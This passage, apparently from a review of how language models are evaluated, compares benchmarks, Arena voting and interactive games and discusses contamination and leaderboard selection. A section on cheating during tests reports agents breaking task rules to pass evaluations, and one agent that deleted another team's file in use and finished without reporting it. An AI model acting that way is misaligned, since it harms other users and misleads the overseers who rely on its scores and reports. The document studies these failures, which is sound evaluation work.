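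This classifies Chatbot Arena as static, whereas Beyer and colleagues had counted it as interactive when its ranking agreed with that of their games. If researchers can classify Arena after seeing the correlation, a high correlation and a low one will both seem to favour games. They have to classify it beforehand for either result to count as evidence.

Low agreement can also come from noise. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, but each has a correlation of only 0.7 with a repeat of itself. Their expected correlation with each other is then also about 0.7, because their random errors are unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 between them would be a smaller disagreement than it seems, since the expected value is 0.7 instead of 1.

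A tester can check whether noise explains a disagreement between tests by dividing each model's matches in two at random and ranking the models on each half. If the halves agree with each other much better than they agree with another test, noise can't fully explain the disagreement. He and colleagues used a check of this kind. Their ranking from hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, the hard multiple-choice exam. For economic games, in which players divide or trade resources, the correlation was −0.05. With ten models, each figure has a standard error of about 0.33 when there is no true association, so the exact figures mean little. But the rankings from economic games, bluffing games and simple matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma each differed from the overall ranking by more than their own unreliability could explain.

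The records of play also explain some of the difference. GPT-5 mini was one of the two best models overall, but in the bargaining game it accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half.

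## Which capabilities each approach reveals

A bargaining game in which GPT-5 mini could accept or refuse offers revealed its tendency to accept bad ones. A rank alone couldn't have shown this. To find the abilities behind a score, some researchers compare it with results on tests of single skills, while others change only the form of a task.

### Exams, games and cognitive tests

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models on clembench games and two sets of fixed questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult puzzles about language, mathematics and common sense. The models came from four families and had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All averaged above 70% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

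Larger models generally did better on both the questions and the games, but the gaps between models were wider on most of the games. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama differed much more in the drawing, reference and private/shared games than on MMLU. Momentè and colleagues then compared the larger Llama with a Qwen model of almost the same size. The two scored about the same on the fixed questions but differed more in the drawing game, the private/shared game and two variants of Wordle. The researchers concluded that larger models know more, whatever their family, but aren't necessarily better at interaction.

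Their measure of separation, the ratio between two models' scores, tends to be larger on hard tests, where scores are low. A 10-point gap doubles a score of 10 but raises a score of 70 by only 14%. Random guessing also scores about 25% on MMLU, because each question has four options, while a clembench score can fall to zero. A gap is informative only if it exceeds the margin of error, which is wider for a game with a few dozen episodes than for an exam with thousands of questions.

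To find out which abilities the scores reflected, the researchers gave the same models eleven cognitive tests. The working-memory test showed a series of letters, and the model had to say whether each one matched the letter three places earlier. In the test of emotional intelligence, the model read a short dialogue and rated how strongly a character felt each of four emotions. The pragmatics test covered meaning beyond the literal, such as irony. Here is how four of the tests correlated with MMLU and with the private/shared game, in which one player keeps track of what the other knows. The figures are Kendall's tau, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level:

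| Cognitive test | MMLU | Private/shared game |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Pragmatics | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 0.62* |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.98* |

Across all the games and question sets, working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. For working memory, the difference between the game and MMLU is very small. Eight models make 28 pairs, and a tau of 0.50 means that MMLU and the memory test ranked 21 of them in the same order. The game's tau corresponds to 22 pairs in the same order, five in the opposite order and one tie. The result for emotional intelligence is much clearer, since the game and the test ranked no pair in opposite orders.

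The researchers calculated 77 such correlations for five games and two question sets. Even if none of the abilities were related to any of the scores, about four correlations would have passed the 5% threshold by chance. The games' scores also correlated with IFEval at 0.62 to 0.76, so some of the apparent links may come from a general ability to follow instructions.

The test of emotional intelligence is itself reference-based, because a program compares the model's ratings with stored ones. A fixed test can therefore measure this ability, at least as the test defines it. MMLU doesn't measure it because its questions cover academic subjects. The finding supports broader exams as much as it supports games. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They also had the models answer without reasoning step by step, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight.

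### One task, told whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, isolated the effect of conversation more directly. They split each of about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that a user might supply one at a time. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. The split version first asks how long Jay needs. Later pieces mention a snowball fight with his sister, his speed, his target and finally the melting.

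A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three hours. This last piece of the problem changes the answer to five, because eight of the twenty snowballs made each hour melt, leaving only twelve. The model then has to replace an answer it has already given, which never happens when it receives the whole problem at once.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best, and rewords it slightly. A program scores every answer the model being tested attempts and counts the best one, which gives the model an advantage over the single-message version, where it has only one attempt. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. If the splitting had lost information, scores on the list would fall too.

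OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got these scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Bulleted list | Split over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

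Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models kept 95% of their original score with the bulleted list and 61% with the split version. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused a large loss.

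The researchers used the ten repeats of each instruction to measure aptitude, defined as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability, defined as the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but not consistently. A tester who runs each item only once, with everything in one message, would not see this problem.

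The experiment still uses answer keys and unit tests, so its result supports changing the input, not giving up references. Its idealised user always supplies every piece of information eventually and never changes their mind, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. That is plausible, but a real user who read "three hours" might also immediately object that the model had forgotten the melting.

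### Why models lose their way

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same instructions on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. How much a model's performance dropped depended on the task, and the models that did best with whole instructions were not always the most robust. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, one preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on whole questions, at 85%, but dropped to 55% when the questions came in pieces. GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70% to 77%, so a buyer comparing the two on single-turn scores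 would have chosen the model that was less accurate in conversation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies misled them. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by only 0.027 on average. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than in the single-message version. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one of them improved the result. Trying several replacements per conversation makes it more likely that one will improve the result by chance, though a check on one model found that the edits helped more than generating the replies again.

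These results qualify the argument that games are valuable because a model's earlier moves affect what it faces later. Most of the single replies that the researchers replaced had not affected the final score. But one bad reply could have a large effect, as the clue that led to "eyesore" did in the Taboo game.

Training can remove much of the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait while information is missing, then answer as it would if given the whole instruction at once. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learned its final answers from its own single-turn behaviour, so the original loss probably came more from answering too early than from a lack of skill at the tasks.

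Evidence is mixed on whether extended reasoning helps. Laban and colleagues found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the others. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which used different conversations, turning on reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points. The gains were smallest where the model had to refrain from acting, which again suggests that acting too soon is the hardest part of the problem to fix.

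However, a model whose score falls only slightly over several turns may still be weaker than one whose score falls further. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested models that use software tools to answer a request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 6.1 points between the opening request and the second follow-up, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell by only 2.1. But Opus still scored 68.6% on the second follow-up, well above GPT-5.4-mini's 57.6% on the opening request. The size of the losses is uncertain because the LLM judge couldn't see the tool results from earlier requests and may have marked down answers that reused them.

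### Gathering evidence and giving it up

With split instructions, the user decides what to reveal. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) instead made the model request the information it needs. They built 474 small logic games, each with five levels of difficulty. In one of the simplest, the program hides a number from 1 to 4. On each turn, the model can check one property, such as whether the number is odd or greater than 2, or test a single candidate. The model chooses when to submit its answer.

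Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% of the games and Claude 4.5 solved nearly as many, but Gemini needed about half as many turns. The wide spread between models is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers dropped games on which GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 succeeded more than 90% or less than 10% of the time.

They also changed the conditions for four models. These are the percentages of games solved:

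| Model | Asks for evidence | Gets all evidence at once | Asks, with irrelevant text added | Asks, with one answer later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 42.8 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 36.0 |

Whether a model had to ask for evidence or received it all at once made surprisingly little difference to its success rate. Two models did slightly better one way and two the other. A fixed puzzle with all the evidence printed would therefore have given similar success rates, but it couldn't have shown how efficiently each model asked questions.

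Corrections were a much bigger obstacle. In this version, the program answers the model's second question falsely and corrects the answer on the next turn. The model ends up with the same true information, but success fell by 5 to 17 points. Many of the models seem to have kept conclusions based on the false answer.

Models also had trouble identifying which evidence they needed. After solving a game with all the evidence, each model marked the observations that it classed as unnecessary. Gemini marked 83% of the observations, and its success rate fell from 71% to 49% when it had only the rest.

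These results depend partly on rule-following, as they do in clembench. Gemini ended 316 episodes with a badly formatted move and ran out of turns in only one. If those counts cover all 2,370 combinations of game and difficulty, format errors caused about half of its failures. Its score may understate its reasoning ability.

### Playing both sides

Fan and colleagues' games have no other players, but He and colleagues had each model play both sides of six hidden-role games and rated the sides separately. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions while hidden spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rating of the ten models on the Resistance side (1,296) because it kept spies off the teams it proposed, but it was only average as a spy (1,076). Qwen2.5-3B had a similar spy rating (1,050) but the lowest rating on the Resistance side (603). Deceiving others and detecting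 deception are evidently different skills, which a single rating for the game would not distinguish.

The records also show when a skill fails. In Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Players give clues to prove they know it without revealing it to the Chameleon, and then discuss whom to accuse. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but they named it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, usually while explaining why someone's clue was suspicious. A Chameleon who was caught guessed the word in 63% of games after such a slip and in 15% otherwise. The instructions didn't warn players that the Chameleon could read the discussion, so a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the slips.

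Fixed questions can predict some of the results of hidden-role games. Models' ratings in these games had Spearman correlations of 0.90 with their scores on ToMBench and 0.87 with their scores on FANToM, two benchmarks with questions about what characters in a story or conversation know and believe. How well the models kept secrets in two games also correlated with their FANToM scores (0.85 and 0.91), much more strongly than with their scores on general knowledge tests (0.34 to 0.51). The ten models differed greatly in size, which raises such correlations. Even so, a tester who only wanted to rank these models by social reasoning could have used one of these benchmarks. The scores would not have shown, however, that the better models kept the secret in their clues and then gave it away in the discussion.

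A model can win a game without having the skill the game is supposed to test. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants may bribe a sheriff not to inspect their bags. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time, and Qwen inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5 mini inspected only 20% of them and usually took the money, which raised its own score but helped the smuggler more. Qwen may have worked out that inspecting was the better choice, but a habit of inspecting bags would have done just as well.

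### The same games in thirty languages

Running the same game in different languages also holds the task fixed. Hakimov and colleagues ran nine models through 14 clembench games in 30 languages, for about 108,000 episodes. GPT-5.4 had an average clemscore of 88.8, Claude Opus 4.8 had 78.9, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 62.6. Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 24 official languages of the European Union. The smallest lead was 5.6 points, in Greek, and the largest was 35.8 points, in Irish.

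GPT-5.4 played as well in Maltese as in English, so the games are no harder in a small language for a model fluent in it. GLM-5.2 fell from 65.6 in English to 40.5 in Irish. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, averaged 40.5 and the far smaller Gemma 4 averaged 50.3.

The researchers also grouped the games by the ability each mainly tests. Models averaged 71.5 on games about identifying or copying pictures and 39.1 on games about words. The word games include Wordle, which may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that models are worse at words than at pictures. Small differences between languages are also unreliable, because the researchers ran the games once in each language, had native speakers check only six languages, and traced a few scores near zero to faulty parsing rules.

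In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in different languages. Across 518,400 games with three small models, English was the strongest language on average and Hebrew was among the weakest. Nim, a game where players take turns removing objects from piles, has a known winning strategy. Two of the models used it far less often in Arabic and Hebrew than in other languages, although they evidently knew it.

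When Gemma played noughts and crosses in German, it lost more often than it won, with a margin (the share of games won minus the share lost) of −0.22. The margin rose to +0.20 when it received the same German instructions but reasoned in English. A translated version of MMLU predicted fairly well which languages each model would win in, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.92 across eight languages, but only the games showed that the language of reasoning was part of the problem.

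Game scores can also fail to reflect what people like about a model. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, came third in Hakimov and colleagues' English games but 91st on Arena. They suggest that it plays reliably but that people don't enjoy chatting with it as much. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that most benchmarks were unrelated to people's ratings for language assistance. Votes are the most direct evidence of tone and helpfulness, even though formatting and confidence also affect them.

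### Work that takes hours

Most votes, quiz items and games take only minutes. To measure longer work, METR estimates a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated that the best model then available had a horizon of about an hour on mostly software tasks, and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

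*AutoLab* (2026) tests whether models keep improving their work, which a test that asks for one short answer can't measure. It gives them 36 research and engineering tasks. In one, the model has two hours to speed up a program that initially takes about 750 milliseconds to run. Claude Opus 4.6 led in all four task categories, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in second place. *AutoLab* attributes the weaker results of models such as GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 mainly to stopping too early, not to a lack of ability.

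### Capabilities compared

The table classifies a mixed test as interaction-based if the model's moves affect its next input. "Argument only" marks a judgement without direct evidence.

| Capability | Reference-based | Preference-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Strong: Chandak and colleagues' judges agreed with human graders | Weak: Chiang and colleagues' voters overlooked factual errors | Indirect: Cheng and colleagues' models used a known strategy in some languages more than others |
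| Exact reasoning | Strong: Chandak and colleagues checked mathematics answers by rule | Argument only: voters may not check each step | Strong, but mixed with format errors in Fan and colleagues' games |
| Tone and helpfulness | Weak: Schaeffer and colleagues found language assistance unrelated to most benchmarks | Strong, but mixed with formatting, as Zilinskas and colleagues found | Weak: Hakimov and colleagues' third-placed model ranked 91st in votes |
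| Following rules over turns | Argument only: a script can add rules at each turn but can't react to the replies | Weak: Chiang and colleagues' conversations averaged 1.3 turns | Strong: clembench reports unfinished games separately |
| Repairing misunderstandings | Weak: whole instructions hid the losses that Laban and colleagues found | Partial: Arena tracks how agents respond to users' corrections | Strong: corrections set back all four models that Fan and colleagues tested |
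| Modelling a partner or opponent | Partial: quizzes about beliefs predicted He and colleagues' hidden-role ratings | Argument only: a good reply has to suit its reader | Strong: He and colleagues found different strengths in different roles |
| Long work | Argument only: a short item can't test persistence | Partial: Arena ranks agents partly by users' reactions to whole jobs | Strong: METR and *AutoLab* measure it directly |

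## Contamination, gaming and saturation

A model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, its developer may have entered many versions and published only the best score, or it may have found a way to score well without doing the task as intended. A test can also become saturated without any of this. Quizzes, votes and games all have these problems, but in different forms.

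### Looking for memorised answers

The most direct way to find out whether models have memorised a test is to write a second one like it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had people write more than a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the originals in difficulty. No model could have trained on the new problems, because nobody had published them. A model that had memorised GSM8K should therefore do worse on GSM1k, while one that had learned to solve such problems should score about the same on both.

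Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Chance doesn't explain a gap that large, since a model whose true accuracy is 80% on both sets would rarely show a gap of more than about 3 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps. But the best models of the time hardly dropped, so memorised answers had inflated some scores but did not explain the field's progress.

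The comparison becomes less reliable the more the tests differ in difficulty. A fresh test also stops being fresh as soon as a tester sends the questions to a company's model over the internet, because the company then has them.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

A parallel version of SWE-bench Verified is harder to write because the benchmark's problems come from faults in real projects. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024, after experts screened 1,699 candidates. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

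OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 coding problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

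The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, which models solved more reliably, so the audit doesn't show that most of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. If no model could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was already within three points of it. In that case, the benchmark was close to saturation when the leading model still hadn't solved about a fifth of the problems.

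A model that remembers the original fix can get past this limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, added this setting in about version 4.1. It had presumably learned this from Django's release notes.

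A model that has seen the solution to a faulty problem can pass from memory a test that an equally able model fails. Unlike random errors in an answer key, these faults can therefore change a ranking.

To find out how widespread the memorising was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini gave the new line of code and its line numbers from only a problem's identification code. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but doesn't show how much it raised their scores. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but the finding is more credible because it also implicates OpenAI's own model.

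OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems has risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit's figures suggest that the top score was too high. Human reviewers judged 249 problems broken, which leaves 65.9% of the benchmark. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% must therefore have passed broken problems that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the reviewers said the main fault was that the tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed about another 5% where the tests or the description should have made it fail. The model may have remembered the solutions or guessed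 the missing details, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing, and its earlier post favoured keeping problems private. Keeping them private makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key, as they did with MMLU.

### Entering ten versions and keeping the best

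Arena's visitors bring their own questions, so a model can't memorise the answers in advance. But a developer can still gain an advantage by entering several versions of a model and choosing which to publish.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined records of 2 million contests with data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased versions at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

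Suppose a developer enters ten versions that are all equally good, and the votes measure each one's rating with a standard error of 5 points. By luck, some versions will score above their true rating and others below it. The developer publishes the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of *n* ratings will on average be too high by

standard error × ∫ *n* *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

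where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal error is below *x*. The integral gives these results:

| Versions entered | Value of the integral | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points |

An 8-point advantage is larger than the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. The advantage grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as each version gets more votes. Four times as many votes per version would halve it.

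Singh and colleagues found larger gains in their own simulation but report them inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, so luck accounts for only part of the gain.

They also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Luck alone can therefore lift a model past four others. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B came out 38 points apart, with nine models in between. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

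### Practising on voters' questions

Developers also get data from the arena, because every contest sends a visitor's question to two models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the contests, while no model from Reka, a small company, took part in more than 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

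To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a model on the same number of examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a benchmark of arena-style questions on which an LLM judge picks the winner. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70%. If people voted as the judge did, that increase would equal a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale. Gains on other kinds of test were limited.

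The model hadn't seen the test questions, but it had practised on similar ones. Whether its score is too high depends on what readers take it to measure. The model had become better at satisfying this judge on the sort of question Arena's visitors ask, perhaps partly by learning the style that wins. But little of the improvement carried over, so the score would mislead a customer who took it as a measure of general ability.

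The first authors work for Cohere, which sells language models and has entered several of them in the arena. They disclose in the paper that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The company's interest is a reason to check the estimates of who received how much data, which rest partly on contests collected from the site over three months. The selection effect follows from arithmetic, so the company's interest doesn't affect it.

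### Arena's reply

LMArena, as the company then called itself, replied within days that the paper contained factual errors and that the simulation was flawed. It compared the argument to calling a star basketball player's shooting record unfair because he is the best of many players. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, so nobody can report just the best result from testing. It added that every developer could submit more models and that those who submitted fewer were not treated unfairly.

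The basketball comparison is partly right. If the true ratings of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is still 5, the highest-scoring version would score about 24 points above the average, and only about 2 of those points would be luck. Voters really would prefer that version. New votes after the release would also remove the luck, as long as the rating excluded the earlier votes.

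But the reply doesn't deal with the unequal number of attempts. A developer with ten attempts can outrank a competitor with one, even if the competitor's models are better on average. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena declined to publish scores for unreleased models because outsiders couldn't test them, but agreed to work on a new way of choosing which models to show.

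Arena had promised stricter rules earlier that April, after Meta's entry turned out to be an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released. Arena still lets developers enter several private versions, according to its FAQ, so readers can't tell from a rating how many versions the developer tried.

### New games and trained players

The games' main protection against contamination is that testers can easily make new instances, such as new Taboo cards. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, went further by varying the games themselves. Their benchmark, PlaySuite, contains 5,734 video games by independent developers, most of them obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have read a guide. Fourteen open models made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games.

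This variety makes the results harder to score because the games have no common measure of success. A language model identifies events in a video of each attempt, such as a higher score or a new level, and a fixed rule converts them into a grade from 0 to 4. In a check on 60 videos, this grade was within one level of a person's 90.4% of the time, which is a loose standard on a five-level scale. Two people's grades were that close 93.0% of the time.

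Developers can still train a model on Taboo even if the test uses new cards. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues did this deliberately in *Playpen* (2025), which turns clembench's games into a training environment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it on new instances of the same games, on games it hadn't played and on ordinary benchmarks. Imitating successful games made the model better at new instances but worse at other skills. It improved more evenly, without losing other skills, when it learned through GRPO by playing and receiving rewards.

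The imitation result shows a risk in relying on fresh instances. The model had never seen the test cards, so a contamination check would have found nothing, yet its score rose while its performance elsewhere declined. The problem resembles practising on arena questions. To detect this kind of problem, testers need games that the developer hasn't trained on, as in the LM Playschool Challenge, and those games remain unfamiliar only until developers train on them too.

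### Cheating during the test

An agent with access to files or the internet can find an answer during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and defines it as solving a task with information that the tester didn't intend the agent to have and that wouldn't be available in the real situation.

Cheating can change scores a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models for the security company Dreadnode on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% when he counted only the tasks they had solved without cheating. Judging by the pass rate alone would have overestimated their ability by more than half.

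Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that all five leading models it examined cheated in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going beyond the task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An LLM monitor checked the records of their reasoning and actions, and because it can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

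Cybersecurity tests may encourage this behaviour, since they ask a model to break into things. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it covers ordinary work instead. It gives 20 models 25 scenarios and reports how often each one cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

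Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A program that checked only the amount of free space would have recorded a success.

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. If models cheat at such different rates on a test that doesn't detect it, the cheating can change their ranking as well as raise their scores. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

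Closed dialogue games offer fewer opportunities to cheat. In Taboo, for example, the guesser has no tools and cannot look up the target word. Interactive tests become easier to cheat on as they come closer to real work, because real work requires access to files, programs and websites.

### Has clembench reached its limit?

In 2024 Beyer and colleagues played four clembench games themselves to see how much room models still had to improve. They completed 10 to 15 episodes of each game and arranged the pairs so that nobody played a game whose instances they had helped create. Their quality scores were 72 in Wordle, 80.5 in Taboo, 95.2 in the drawing game and 100 in the reference game, with a mean of 86.93. The best model at the time had a clemscore of 58.30.

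Two years later, Hakimov and colleagues reported a clemscore of 91.8 for GPT-5.4 in English and 93.9 in Italian. These scores and the earlier result measure different things, so they don't show that models had overtaken people.

A clemscore also accounts for unfinished episodes, while the human figure measures only quality. But the researchers finished every game, so their clemscore on those four games would also be 86.93. GPT-5.4's quality score must have been at least as high as its clemscore.

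The choice of games is a more serious obstacle. GPT-5.4's score is an average over 14 games, ten of which the researchers didn't play in 2024, including negotiating, finding a way around a map and sorting objects. If people scored 98 on those ten, the model would be behind. The instances were also different, and the human players were a handful of experts who played too few episodes for a precise average. A fair comparison would need people to play the same instances of all 14 games.

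The human results still help show how close models are to the limit. Even experts scored only 72 in Wordle, where the first guess is largely luck and every further guess lowers the score. The highest achievable average is therefore below 100, and a model at 92 may have little room to improve. In English, GPT-5.4 was still 7.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, so the games could distinguish those two, but they may not distinguish the newer models that both companies have since released.

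A plateau in benchmark scores can be mistaken for saturation. The best clembench score stayed around 60 between June 2023 and May 2024, and Beyer and colleagues saw signs of "saturation in achievable performance" among commercial models. But humans scored well above that level, and later models also exceeded it.

### Can a contest saturate?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, like TextArena's builders, argue that head-to-head games avoid saturation altogether, in their case because opponents get stronger as models improve. Their chess ratings were widely spread and showed no sign of saturation.

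The closer two models are in strength, the more contests it takes to separate them. Showing that one model beats another 60% of the time, rather than 50%, takes about 100 contests. At 55% it takes nearly 400, and at 51% about 9,600. In practice, a ranking can therefore stop separating the best models because nobody is willing to pay for enough games or votes.

Some games also can't always separate players by skill. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so the game can't show which of them is the better thinker. Rock-paper-scissors is more limited still. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances, will on average break even against anyone, including an opponent who always plays rock, so the results don't measure the opponent's skill. Random play is an equilibrium strategy, which means that if both players use it, neither can do better by changing.

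Colonel Blotto is a richer game of this kind, in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields to win as many as possible. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play each other. Their average scores in Blotto, on a scale from 0 to 100, all lay between 48.5 and 50.6, so a small model scored about the same as one more than twenty times its size. In a game about two competing firms that decide how much to produce, the same models scored between 7.8 and 48.9. The close Blotto scores don't prove that the models had found an equilibrium, since they may just have divided their troops in similar ways.

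Mammadli and colleagues also used a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks losing the item at a price you would have accepted. The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, always did this, so a more capable model could not improve on its strategy. It got the highest score, 74.3, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8, a difference within the margin of error.

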